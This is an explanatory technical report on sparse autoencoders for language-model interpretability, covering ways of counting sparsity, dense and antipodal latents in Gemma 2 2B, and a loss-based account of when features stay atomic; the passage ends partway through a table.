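# Dense and sparse features in language-model autoencoders, and how to measure whether features are atomic

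## Sparse autoencoders and the ways of counting sparsity

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a combination of a few units out of many thousands, and researchers hope that each unit stands for one concept a person can name. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network computes by breaking it into understandable pieces. However, researchers have found that some of the supposedly sparse units are active on a tenth to a half of all text, and that others stand for blends or fragments of concepts even though they look sensible on inspection. Whether either of these is a defect depends on how sparsity is counted, and there are at least three ways to count it.

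### From activations to latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. This vector has 512 numbers in some small models and several thousand in larger ones. Many neurons, the individual positions in the vector, respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

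The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. A 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so when there are more features than that, some directions overlap and the features interfere. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that superposition helps only if features are rarely active, because otherwise the interference cancels the benefit of representing more of them. Researchers therefore assume that the language model's features are sparse before they impose sparsity on an autoencoder.

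A feature here is a property of the input that the language model represents. A latent is one unit in the autoencoder's hidden layer. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both, which is unfortunate because researchers disagree about whether a given latent matches any feature.

The autoencoder works in two steps. In the baseline version of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, with the letters simplified, they are:

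z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is the activation vector for one token and b is a learned offset. The encoder matrix E has one row per latent, c holds one further offset per latent, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result z lists how strongly each latent fires, and most of its entries are zero. The decoder matrix D has one column per latent, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Each latent therefore has an encoder direction and a decoder direction. It fires when x points far enough along its encoder direction, and it then adds its decoder direction, scaled by its activation, to the reconstruction. The two directions can differ in the equations above, although Cunningham and colleagues forced them to coincide. The set of decoder directions is called the dictionary.

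The dictionary is usually much larger than the vector it describes. Bricken and colleagues took a layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors, and Gao and colleagues went up to 16 million latents for GPT-4. With more directions than dimensions, endlessly many combinations add up to the same x. Something has to pick one of them, and that is the job of sparsity in the training loss:

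loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latent activations times a constant λ that the researcher tunes. Dorrell (2026) explains in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that one could reduce this penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking z and lengthening the decoder directions to match. The standard fix is to hold every decoder direction at length one. It is an empirical finding that the latents often make sense to people, since the loss has no term for meaning.

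Several methods keep most of z at zero. The L1 penalty grows with the total size of the activations. It drives weak activations to zero but also shrinks strong ones, which Gao and colleagues consider a drawback. They use TopK instead, which keeps the k largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Beyond Token Scale*, keeps the nk largest activations across a batch of n inputs, so one token can use more latents than another. JumpReLU has a learned threshold for each latent. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), it sets activations below the threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. All of these methods fit the general form in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), which consists of an encoder, a nonlinearity that induces sparsity, a decoder and an optional penalty. None of them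 limits how often a latent can fire over a whole corpus.

### One table, three counts

Different notions of sparsity are easy to confuse. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) state the sparsity hypothesis as a claim about inputs: a typical activation vector needs only a few features. They also expect most features to be active on few inputs, which is a different claim. A toy table shows why the two differ. Each row is a token, each column is a latent, and a 1 means that the latent fires.

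| Token | A | B | C | D | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of tokens | 75% | 25% | 25% | 0% | mean 1.25 |

The total of each row is L0, the number of latents active on one input. The share of ones in a column is that latent's density. For a pair of columns, simultaneous inactivity is the number of inputs on which both latents are off. This is four of the eight tokens for B and C, but only one for A and B. Every row looks sparse, with at most two latents on, even though latent A is on for three quarters of the tokens.

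Counting the latents active on an input requires a threshold for "active". *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, counts any activation above zero. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses a threshold of 0.00001. Because many negligible activations can still inflate the count, it also reports the number of latents needed to reach 75% or 95% of the total activation on an input. Deng and colleagues found evidence of this problem when they ran sparse coding, a related method, on artificial data with a known number of active features. The count of non-zero coefficients was too high. Dividing the average sum of the coefficients by the average largest coefficient gave a more accurate estimate. This ratio equals the plain count when all active coefficients are the same size, and it stayed close to the true number up to a value of about 20 before flattening out.

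*Towards Understanding Sparse Filtering* (Zennaro and Chen, 2016), which analyzes an older learning algorithm, uses "population sparsity" to mean that few features describe each sample and "lifetime sparsity" to mean that each feature is active on few samples. Sparse filtering is also designed to produce high dispersal, meaning that all features have roughly the same mean squared activation. High dispersal doesn't guarantee lifetime sparsity, as *No more meta-parameter tuning in unsupervised sparse feature learning* (2014) points out. For example, a thousand units that each fire half the time at equal strength have perfect dispersal, but each is active on too many samples to be lifetime sparse. The same paper defines the strictest combination of population and lifetime sparsity, in which each input activates exactly one unit and every unit is active for equally many inputs. Each of m units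 must then have a density of 1/m.

Some of this older work directly controlled how often each unit fires across samples, but not how many units fire on each sample. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for low-level Local Image Descriptors* (2013) describes a penalty that pulls each unit's average firing rate towards a target, in the hope that the code for any one sample will also be sparse. TopK autoencoders instead fix the number of units that fire on each sample, and don't constrain how often each unit fires.

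Zhang and Wang rename row sparsity "data-wise sparsity" and column sparsity "feature-wise sparsity". They warn that people conflate the two, and they argue that loss functions often implicitly encourage feature-wise sparsity, since reducing the total activation also reduces the number of inputs on which latents fire. That seems right for the table as a whole, but it does not follow for any particular column, because the L1 penalty depends on the size of each cell and not on which column it is in. One latent that fires at strength 1 on half of all tokens adds the same penalty as fifty latents that each fire at strength 1 on 1% of them.

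### What a per-input budget fixes

Add up all the ones in the toy table and there are ten. Divide by the eight tokens and the answer is 1.25, the mean L0. Summing the densities along the bottom (0.75 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0) gives 1.25 again, as it must, since both sums count the same ones. For a dictionary of m latents with densities p₁ to pₘ:

mean L0 = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ

The average density is the mean L0 divided by the size of the dictionary. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how models develop during pretraining, reports this quotient as a percentage called "active density". It can be computed without examining individual columns, so it doesn't measure how the columns differ.

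A dictionary of 16,384 latents with a mean L0 of 82 has an average density of 0.5%. If 40 of those latents each fired on 30% of tokens, they would make up 12 of the 82 active latents on an average token, so about 0.24% of the dictionary would account for almost 15% of all firings. The other 16,344 latents would have an average density of 0.43%. Someone who knows only the dictionary size and mean L0 can't tell this dictionary from one in which every latent fires on 0.5% of tokens.

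The sparsity budget limits how many latents can be dense. Each latent with a density above 10% adds more than 0.1 to the mean L0, so a mean L0 of 82 allows fewer than 820 of them, about 5% of this dictionary. A large budget in a small dictionary can also force latents to be dense. Gao and colleagues note that many latents fire extremely densely in an autoencoder with 2,048 latents and k = 512, where the average density has to be 25% whatever the language model represents. Wang and colleagues use 65,536 latents and a budget of 128, which gives an average density of 0.2%, so the budget does not explain why a latent in such a dictionary would fire on a third of all tokens.

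### Why being off together says little

Two latents that respond to related things should fire together more often than chance. For sparse latents, how often they agree (both on or both off) is a nearly worthless measure of this, because both are off on most tokens. If two latents each fire on 10,000 of a million tokens and never fire together, they still agree on 98% of the tokens.

| Both on | Only the first on | Only the second on | Both off | Agreement | Phi |
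|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 985,000 | 99.00% | 0.49 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 980,100 | 98.02% | 0.00 |
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 980,000 | 98.00% | −0.01 |

In the top row, the two latents are strongly linked, since each fires on half of the tokens where the other fires. In the middle row, they are unrelated. Each fires on 1% of the million tokens, so chance alone would produce 100 joint firings (1% of 1% of a million). The agreement rate is nearly the same in both rows because both latents are off on almost all tokens, and those tokens count as agreement.

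The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two on/off variables. Call the four counts a (both on), b (only the first), c (only the second) and d (both off). Then:

phi = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

It is 0 when the latents are independent and 1 when they always fire together. In the top row, the numerator is 4.9 billion and the denominator is 9.9 billion, so the value is 0.49. In the middle row, ad and bc are equal, so they cancel.

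But phi can also miss latents that are mutually exclusive. The two latents in the bottom row never fire on the same token, which might be a sign that one has taken over cases from the other, yet their phi is only −0.01, the lowest value possible when both densities are 1%. A search for mutually exclusive latents therefore needs to compare the number of joint firings with the number expected by chance, which is 100 here, rather than look for a strongly negative phi.

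How often two latents are off together is a much more informative statistic for dense latents than for rare ones. Two latents with densities p and q must both be off on at least 1 − p − q of all inputs, which is 98% for the pair above. They can avoid ever being off together only if p and q add up to at least 100%, so at least one of them must fire on half of all inputs or more. Dorrell finds that features that are never off together are unstable under the training loss when their directions are closely aligned.

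### Dense, rare and dead latents

In this report, a dense latent is one that fires on more than 10% of tokens, unless the study under discussion uses a different threshold. Some dense latents appear in well-trained dictionaries, and people disagree about whether they reflect something in the language model. The term "rare" is used more loosely. A latent with a density of 0.01% fires on 100 tokens in a million, and sparse autoencoders were supposed to produce latents like that.

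A dead latent is one that has stopped firing, but papers define this differently. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without a firing. *Learning to Read Out* uses a firing rate below one in a million, and *SynthSAEBench* requires no firings at all on the evaluation set. A latent that fires on average once every five million tokens is dead by the one-in-a-million rule and probably alive by the 10-million-token rule. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures, and 7% in their largest autoencoder with them. One remedy, which Bricken and colleagues used, is to reset the encoder weights of dead latents towards data that the autoencoder reconstructs badly.

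Dead latents also distort the averages. If half of the 16,384 latents in the earlier example were dead, the other half would have a mean density of 1%, twice the mean across all latents. A latent's density also depends on the corpus. A latent for Korean text would be rare on English web pages but dense in a Korean newspaper.

Measuring how sparse a latent is does not establish what the latent means. Zhang and Wang imagine one that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, about 0.01% of tokens in all. It is very sparse, but it mixes two unrelated things. A latent that fired on every noun would be coherent despite being very dense.

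### Monosemantic and atomic

A latent is monosemantic if it responds to one coherent concept. The latent that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles is not monosemantic. A monosemantic latent can still represent a compound of simpler concepts.

Drawings of three shapes (circle, triangle, square) in four colours (white, red, green, black) can be encoded with two different dictionaries. One has a latent for each shape and each colour, seven in all, and uses two per drawing. The other has a latent for each combination, such as "red triangle" or "green square", twelve in all, and uses one per drawing. The red-triangle latent is monosemantic, since only red triangles activate it, but it isn't atomic, because it can be split into red and triangle.

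The sparsity penalty is lower when a single latent represents the compound. Suppose that red and triangle are perpendicular unit vectors and that a red triangle is their sum. Two separate latents each fire at strength 1, giving an L1 penalty of 2. A single latent that points halfway between them reconstructs the same vector at strength √2, giving a penalty of about 1.41. L0 also falls from 2 to 1. Using a latent for each compound requires a larger dictionary, with twelve latents instead of seven. In toy experiments of this kind, sufficiently wide autoencoders learn a latent for the red triangle.

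If all twelve combinations of colour and shape are equally common, each colour latent fires on 25% of drawings, each shape latent on 33% and each compound latent on about 8%. By the 10% convention, the atomic latents are all dense and the compound ones are not. Real text has far more than seven concepts, so this toy example is a limited guide to it, but it does show that optimising for sparser latents can conflict with making them more atomic.

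*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists composite latents among the typical failures that sparsity pressure produces. It also lists splitting, where a broad latent for punctuation marks divides into latents for commas, periods and question marks, and absorption, where a general latent stops firing on the cases that a more specific one now covers.

Sparsity can also favor atomic features over merged ones. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) imagine someone with a very small vocabulary who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". This saves a dictionary entry and a word in each description. But a tree without a sidewalk then needs a description like "nosidewalk sidewalktree", which saves nothing over having the separate words "sidewalk" and "tree". They prove a related theorem about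 the size of the dictionary and the largest number of features that any input needs. If the inputs explore every combination of atoms richly enough, no well-behaved dictionary that describes them all exactly can have a lower maximum than the atomic dictionary, and any such dictionary with fewer entries has a maximum at least twice as high.

The theorem doesn't apply to the coloured drawings because no drawing is both red and green, so they don't meet its condition. Whether sparsity favours compounds or atoms therefore seems to depend on how freely concepts recombine in the data, which isn't readily known for real text.

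This report uses "atomisation" for what the literature calls "atomicity", meaning the degree to which each latent in a dictionary stands for one concept that does not break down into other concepts in that dictionary. Authors use different standards. Peng and colleagues treat the atoms as part of the language model. In their view, the atoms form the one efficient dictionary behind the model's representations, which an autoencoder either recovers or misses. Zhang and Wang call a unit atomic if an explanation assigns credit to it directly, without dividing it further within the chosen scheme of explanation, so "red triangle" might be atomic for one purpose and not for another. The dictionary-based standard used here is more modest than Peng and colleagues' and stricter than Zhang and Wang's. It also has the advantage of being testable, for instance by training a second autoencoder on the decoder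 directions of the first.

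## Dense latents in Gemma 2 2B and what they track

A latent that fires on a third of all tokens could reflect something in the language model, or it could be a by-product of autoencoder training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that such latents reflect something in the model. They studied Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, mostly using Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders for that model. The autoencoders they used have about 16,000 latents each and take as input the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads and adds its output to.

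### Removing the dense directions

Their main experiment took place at layer 25, the last layer of the model. Sun and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder there on a billion tokens of web text and picked out its dense latents. The directions of these latents span a subspace of the activation space. They set the part of every activation vector that lies in this subspace to zero and trained a new autoencoder on the remainder. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the new training data are:

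x′ = x − UUᵀx

As a control, they removed the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents and trained another autoencoder on what was left. They did all of this with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

At both sizes, the autoencoder learned virtually no dense latents once the dense subspace was removed, while the original autoencoder and the control both had far more. Longer training doesn't remove dense latents, since their number levels off within about 100,000 steps.

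This rules out the simplest version of the by-product theory, that training produces dense latents regardless of the data. If it did, the new autoencoder would have learned some from the remaining directions. The density therefore comes from something in that subspace of the activations that is present on a large share of tokens.

The experiment doesn't show that each dense latent stands for one concept. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of many sparse features. Removing the subspace would remove those mixtures too, so the result would look the same. The control matches the number of directions removed but not how much of the activation they carry. Some dense latents lie along directions that account for much of the residual stream's norm, so the main experiment probably removed much more of the signal than the control did. Removing non-dense directions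 with the same total variance would be a stricter comparison.

### Antipodal pairs

Most dense latents have a partner that points the opposite way. Sun and colleagues measure this with an antipodality score. Write eᵢ for the encoder direction of latent i, dᵢ for its decoder direction, and sim for cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The score is:

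sᵢ = max over all j ≠ i of sim(eᵢ, eⱼ) · sim(dᵢ, dⱼ)

In an antipodal pair, the encoder and decoder similarities are both close to −1, so their product is close to 1. Using the product screens out pairs that are opposite in only one of the two. For example, two latents with a decoder similarity of −0.95 and an encoder similarity of −0.1 add nearly opposite vectors to the reconstruction but activate for almost unrelated reasons, and their score is only 0.095. Since neither similarity can exceed 1 in magnitude, a score above 0.9 requires both to exceed 0.9 in magnitude.

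Two near-copies of the same latent would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues found that scores near 1 occur only when both similarities are near −1.

The score rises strongly with density. Most dense latents score above 0.9, especially those that fire on more than 30% of tokens. The same trend appears in TopK autoencoders for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B and at an earlier layer of Gemma Scope, so it is not specific to one model or activation function.

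Together, the two latents in a pair encode a position on a single line through activation space. JumpReLU and TopK latents can't go negative in these autoencoders, so each latent covers only one side of the line. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that most dense latents never fire on the same token as their partner, as expected if the two cover opposite sides. The density of a single latent therefore understates how often the model uses the line. If one latent fires on 30% of tokens and its partner on another 40%, the model uses the line on 70%.

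The pairing comes from the autoencoder's design, though the line seems to belong to the language model. Dorrell proves for a simplified case that a pair is the most efficient way to encode a dense variable without negative activations. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes keeping the activations with the largest absolute values, positive or negative, so that one latent can represent two opposing concepts. Dorrell credits Sun and colleagues with finding that the pairs disappear under this rule.

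### Sorting dense latents by what they track

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents into six classes, each with an automated test.

| Class | What the test measures | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation with the distance from the last period, the last newline or the start of the text | Above 0.4, positive or negative |
| Context-binding | Share of changes under steering that go in the intended direction | Above 0.75 |
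| Nullspace | Share of the encoder direction that lies in the 10 directions with the least effect on next-token scores | Above 0.2 |
| Alphabet | Share of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens that start with the same character | At least 90% |
| Meaningful-word | How well the token's part of speech predicts whether the latent fires (AUC) | Above 0.75 |
| Principal-component | Cosine similarity with the direction of greatest variance | Above 0.75 |

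They chose the cutoffs as reasonable values for an overview and didn't expect the tests to be perfect. When a latent passed two tests, they assigned it to the class whose test they trusted more.

**Position latents** are the easiest to understand. Sun and colleagues tested for them on 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each. For every token, they projected the activation onto the latent's decoder direction and compared the result with the token's distance from each of the three boundaries. They used the projection instead of the latent's own activation because they expected the direction to carry position information even at values too small to make the latent fire. The latents that pass form clear groups of outliers, although the threshold, a rank correlation of 0.4, is not very high and corresponds to only 16% of the variance in the ranks.

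The paragraph latents also passed a test in which the researchers added extra line breaks to a text purely as formatting. The latents did not respond to these breaks, so they seem to track real paragraph breaks, for which newlines are only a rough proxy. Sentence latents are harder to separate from paragraph latents because periods and newlines tend to occur together. It makes sense for position to be dense because it is always relevant to the next token. For example, how long a sentence has been going on affects the chance of a period at every point in it.

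**Meaningful-word latents** fire mainly on nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The test used 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of English text with every word labeled by part of speech. Single categories such as "verb" were poor predictors of when the latents fire. The combined category did better, with an AUC of about 0.8 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) for many dense latents in early layers. For a yes-or-no predictor like this one, the AUC is the average of its accuracy on tokens where the latent fires and its accuracy on tokens where it doesn't, so 0.8 means that the category gets about one case in five wrong.

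The published examples suggest the label is only approximate. In one pair at layer 2, one latent fires on words with a lot of meaning. Its partner fires on words like "the" and "in", but also on proper nouns, which the definition counts as meaningful.

**Alphabet latents** raise or lower the scores of many possible next tokens that start with the same letter. Sun and colleagues found them by calculating which tokens each decoder direction promotes and suppresses. At layer 25, they found 114 alphabet latents, of which only 21 are dense. One dense latent for R fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most start with that letter. A narrower latent for tokens that start with "br" fires on just 0.6%. The researchers attribute this range to feature splitting. The R and "br" latents have the same kind of effect, which shows that density can depend on how broad a latent is.

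**Nullspace latents** affect the model's output indirectly. The model's last step multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score. Some directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on these scores, even though a substantial part of the vector's length lies along them. Sun and colleagues used the singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix to rank directions by their effect on the scores, and took the bottom 10. At layer 25, 99.6% of all latents have less than a fifth of their encoder direction in the space spanned by these 10 directions. Of the remaining 0.4%, 75% are dense, and these dense latents make up 40% of all dense latents at that layer.

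A model can use directions that have little direct effect on its predictions to adjust how certain those predictions are. Just before the last step, the model applies RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its overall size. A large component in one of these directions makes the vector longer, so the division shrinks everything else. The differences between token scores then shrink, and the prediction becomes less certain. For example, if one token scores 5 points higher than another, its predicted probability is about 148 times as high. If the scores shrink by a fifth, the gap falls to 4 points and the ratio to about 55.

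Sun and colleagues tested this mechanism by removing the information along each latent's decoder direction and measuring the change in entropy, the uncertainty of the model's prediction. Some nullspace latents had a much larger effect than the 50 random latents used for comparison, and latent 14325 had by far the largest. Removing the pair it belongs to lowered the entropy, which fits the mechanism, because RMSNorm shrinks the scores less without the extra length. The effect was much smaller when they repeated the test with the RMSNorm scaling frozen at its original value. This is the best causal evidence in the study that a dense latent has a specific function.

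Removing some of the other nullspace latents had a negligible effect on entropy, so the entropy explanation doesn't cover the whole class. The researchers speculate that these latents carry other internal signals, perhaps one related to attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their content.

**Principal-component latents** matter mostly because there are so few of them. An autoencoder trained only to minimize reconstruction error might use its dense latents to cover the top few principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and the latents would then reveal little about the model's concepts. An earlier workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (Stolfo, Wu and Sachan, 2025), reported that dense latents align with the principal directions of variance. The full study narrows this claim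 considerably. One antipodal pair consistently covers most of the top component, but the other dense latents have little of their length even in the top five. Changing the dictionary size or L0 neither removes the pair nor adds many more like it, and it is unclear what the pair means.

### Latents whose meaning depends on the text

The context-binding class is the most interesting for asking whether features are atomic, because its members may not have a fixed meaning. Sun and colleagues noticed that some dense latents in the middle layers fire on long unbroken stretches of text, and that the topic of these stretches differs between texts. In an article about a casino, latent 7541 at layer 12 fires on facts about the casino, and its antipodal partner, latent 2009, fires on passages about the search for a buyer. In another text, 7541 fires on healthcare and 2009 on a press conference.

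The researchers also asked the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to explain latent 7541 from five examples at a time. When all five came from the same text, it often gave a very specific explanation, such as that the latent fires on mentions of a particular rock band or on the effects of trauma on children. Its explanations were vague when the examples came from five different texts. One was that the latent fires on lists of related items.

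One hypothesis is that the pair works like a register in a computer, a slot that holds whichever idea is current. The slot would always have the same function, but no list of topics could describe the latent because the slot's contents would differ in every text.

To test this, Sun and colleagues used steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations while it generates text. They gave Gemma 2 2B a text of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases where each latent in a pair fired for at least five consecutive tokens. The model first wrote a continuation without steering, and Gemini judged whether it was closer to one latent's phrases, closer to the other's, or unclear. The researchers then generated continuations steered towards each latent by removing the activation's components along the pair's directions and adding that latent's direction at twice the strength it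 had shown earlier in the text.

They scored the cases in which steering changed the verdict, and counted a change as correct if it went towards the intended latent. The changes were correct 76.5% of the time for one pair at layer 12 and 81.5% of the time for one at layer 13. If steering only disturbed the text at random, about half of the changes should be correct, so these pairs seem to influence what the model writes about.

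Gemini then compared the continuations with phrases that had activated the same latents in other texts. The table shows how often the result was "unclear" for the eleven pairs that did best in the steering test, all from layers 12 to 17.

| Phrases used for comparison | Lowest rate of "unclear" | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same text | 2.4% | 5.1% | 3.8% |
| From other texts | 53.1% | 79.8% | 68.9% |

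The register hypothesis predicts this jump, but so does the hypothesis that the direction has one general meaning that is hard to put into words. A continuation about casino ownership won't look much like a phrase about healthcare, even if both are instances of the same abstract property.

In the published continuations of both texts, steering towards latent 7541 produced background facts (who owns the casino, how much aid the US government provided), while steering towards latent 2009 produced current events (the company is looking for a buyer, the ambassador made a statement). This would be consistent with a direction that separates background from the latest developments, although two examples are far too few to establish it.

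Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a general meaning, but they lean towards binding because steering brings up ideas specific to the text. This may be weak evidence. The rest of the text supplies the subject, so adding a general "background facts" direction to a text about a casino would also produce facts specific to that casino. Running the same comparison on latents with a known general meaning would be a useful control. If the rate of "unclear" verdicts rose just as steeply for those latents, the rise would not be evidence for binding.

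Either answer is a problem for the usual way of judging latents. If the binding hypothesis is right, a latent can have a real and consistent function without being monosemantic in the ordinary sense. If the general reading is right, the latent may be monosemantic, but people and language models fail to recognise its concept from examples.

### How the dense latents change across layers

The mix of classes changes across layers, from early dense latents that mostly describe the text so far to late ones that mostly shape the next prediction. Sentence and paragraph latents are prominent before layer 10, and meaningful-word latents are concentrated in the earliest layers. Context-binding latents appear in the middle layers. Alphabet latents are dense only in the final layer, where nullspace latents are also common. Latents that track distance from the start of the text are present throughout.

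Sun and colleagues also compared the subspaces that the dense latents span at different layers, this time using a density threshold of 20%. They used the median principal angle, which is near 0° when two subspaces largely overlap and near 90° when they are unrelated. Layers 0 to 4 share one dense subspace, and layers 10 to 22 share another. The last few layers differ from both. Subspaces spanned by 100 random non-dense latents had angles near 90° for every pair of layers, so arbitrary sets of latents don't show this overlap.

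The share of latents that are dense is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. In layers 0 to 4 it fluctuates, but only for latents just above the 5% and 10% thresholds, not for those above 20% or 30%. The researchers attribute this to variability in training. They thereby concede a little to the other side of the dispute, because their explanation implies that whether a latent counts as dense can depend on the training run if its density is near the threshold.

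### What remains unexplained

The six classes cover less than half of the dense latents. Coverage is better at the end of the model, in layer 25, where nullspace latents account for 40% of the dense latents and alphabet latents for 20%, so most of the unexplained ones must be in earlier layers. Some of the most frequently active latents point along the same line as the decoder's learned offset. They might scale the average activation up or down, but this is a guess. Sun and colleagues don't claim that every dense latent is meaningful, and their classification covers only one model, with a single dictionary size and sparsity level per layer.

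*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that autoencoders trained from different random seeds find the same dense subspace but not the same dense latents within it. This supports the view that the subspace is a real part of the language model. However, a particular latent may reflect only one of many possible ways to divide the subspace, which is a problem for explaining dense latents individually.

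Sparsity normally helps determine how a dictionary divides a subspace into directions. If two signals each occur independently on 1% of tokens, giving each its own direction adds an average of 0.02 active latents per token. A dictionary that used their sum and difference as directions would reconstruct the activations equally well, but two latents would fire whenever either signal was present, raising the average to almost 0.04. The sparsity constraint therefore favours a separate direction for each signal.

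This advantage disappears if both signals are present on every token, because two latents are then active on every token whichever directions the dictionary uses. The L1 penalty may not help either. If the two signals are independent and follow normal distributions of equal width centred on zero, their sum and difference (rescaled to unit-length directions) have the same distribution as the original signals, so the penalty is the same. Sun and colleagues therefore warn that dense latents may span the model's true dense features without lining up with any of them. They suggest this as one reason some latents respond to both sentence and paragraph boundaries.

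This kind of ambiguity also occurs in sparse latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compared 96 autoencoders for GPT-2 and found that latents that almost never reappear under a new seed still span subspaces that do reappear. Those latents fired on only 0.18% of tokens on average, less often than the stable ones, so the result parallels the workshop finding but doesn't replicate it.

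Penalising dense latents for firing often could do harm if they are interchangeable directions in a real dense subspace. A comment on the forum post *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* warns that splitting them into latents that fire less often might raise interpretability scores while moving the dictionary further from the model's own features.

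## What the training objective does to features that are never off together

The experiments on Gemma 2 2B suggest that dense latents reflect something in the language model, but they don't explain why those latents come in opposite pairs. Dorrell derives the pairs, along with splitting and absorption, from the training loss alone. Dorrell takes the data as given and works out what a dictionary must look like if no small change to it can lower the loss. The answer depends on what each latent does on the tokens where another latent is off.

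### The loss and the condition

The loss is the L1 training loss described earlier, averaged over all tokens:

loss = average of ‖Dz + b − x‖² + 2λ‖z‖₁, with z ≥ 0 and every decoder direction of length one

The factor of 2 is only for convenience. The important difference from a real autoencoder is that there is no encoder. Each token gets whichever non-negative activations z minimise the loss.

To state the condition, rescale each latent's activation by dividing it by its mean over all tokens and subtracting 1. The rescaled activation is −1 when the latent is off and positive when it fires more strongly than its mean. Now pick one latent, i, and keep only the tokens where it is off. For any other latent j, with an angle θ between the two decoder directions, an optimal dictionary must satisfy:

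lowest rescaled activation of j on those tokens ≤ −cos θ ≤ highest rescaled activation of j on those tokens

This is the version for two latents. The full condition covers all latents at once and uses a convex hull, which is easiest to see with three latents, A, B and C. Each token where A is off gives a point whose horizontal coordinate is B's rescaled activation and whose vertical coordinate is C's. The convex hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around all these points. If the point (−cos(A, B), −cos(A, C)) falls outside the hull, some small change to the dictionary lowers the loss.

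For example, suppose A, B and C stand for mutually exclusive categories, each with a fixed strength. A fires on 10% of tokens, B and C on 40% each, and none of them on the remaining 10%. The dots are at (−1, −1), (1.5, −1) and (−1, 1.5), and the band forms a triangle. With perpendicular decoder directions, the marked point is at (0, 0), inside the triangle. With three directions spaced 120° apart in a plane, it is at (0.5, 0.5), outside the triangle, even though each coordinate is within the range of −1 to 1.5 that the two-latent version allows.

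### Why it matters whether both latents can be off

A short calculation shows where the two-latent version comes from. Suppose latent 1 takes over a small part, ε, of what latent 2 does:

z₁ becomes z₁ + ε(z₂ − c)

d₂ becomes d₂ − εd₁

The reconstruction changes only by a constant, which the offset b can cancel. Subtracting c reduces the penalty, but activations can't be negative, so c can't exceed the lowest value of z₂ on the tokens where latent 1 is off.

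Write m₂ for the mean activation of latent 2. The change raises the mean activation of latent 1 by ε(m₂ − c). It also shortens latent 2's decoder direction by about ε cos θ if the cosine is positive. Dorrell shows that penalising each latent's mean activation times the length of its decoder direction has the same optima as fixing the length at one, so the shorter direction saves εm₂ cos θ. The net change in the penalty, leaving out the constant 2λ, is:

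ε(m₂(1 − cos θ) − c)

If this is negative, the change lowers the loss, so the dictionary was not optimal. Requiring it to be at least zero gives the lower limit in the condition. The opposite trade, in which latent 2 takes over part of what latent 1 does, gives the upper limit.

Suppose two latents each fire at strength 1 on 80% of tokens, and the cosine between them is 0.5. If they are sometimes off together, c must be 0, and the trade raises the penalty by 0.4ε. If they are never off together, latent 2 is on whenever latent 1 is off, so c can be 1 and the trade lowers the penalty by 0.6ε. Tokens on which both latents are off therefore keep them from merging.

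The table applies the condition to latents that are either off or on at a fixed strength. A latent with density p has a rescaled activation of −1 when off and (1 − p)/p when on.

| Relation between the two latents | Density of each | Rescaled activation of one while the other is off | Cosines that satisfy the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | −1 or 4 | All |
| Independent | 0.5 | −1 or 1 | All |
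| Independent | 0.8 | −1 or 0.25 | −0.25 to 1 |
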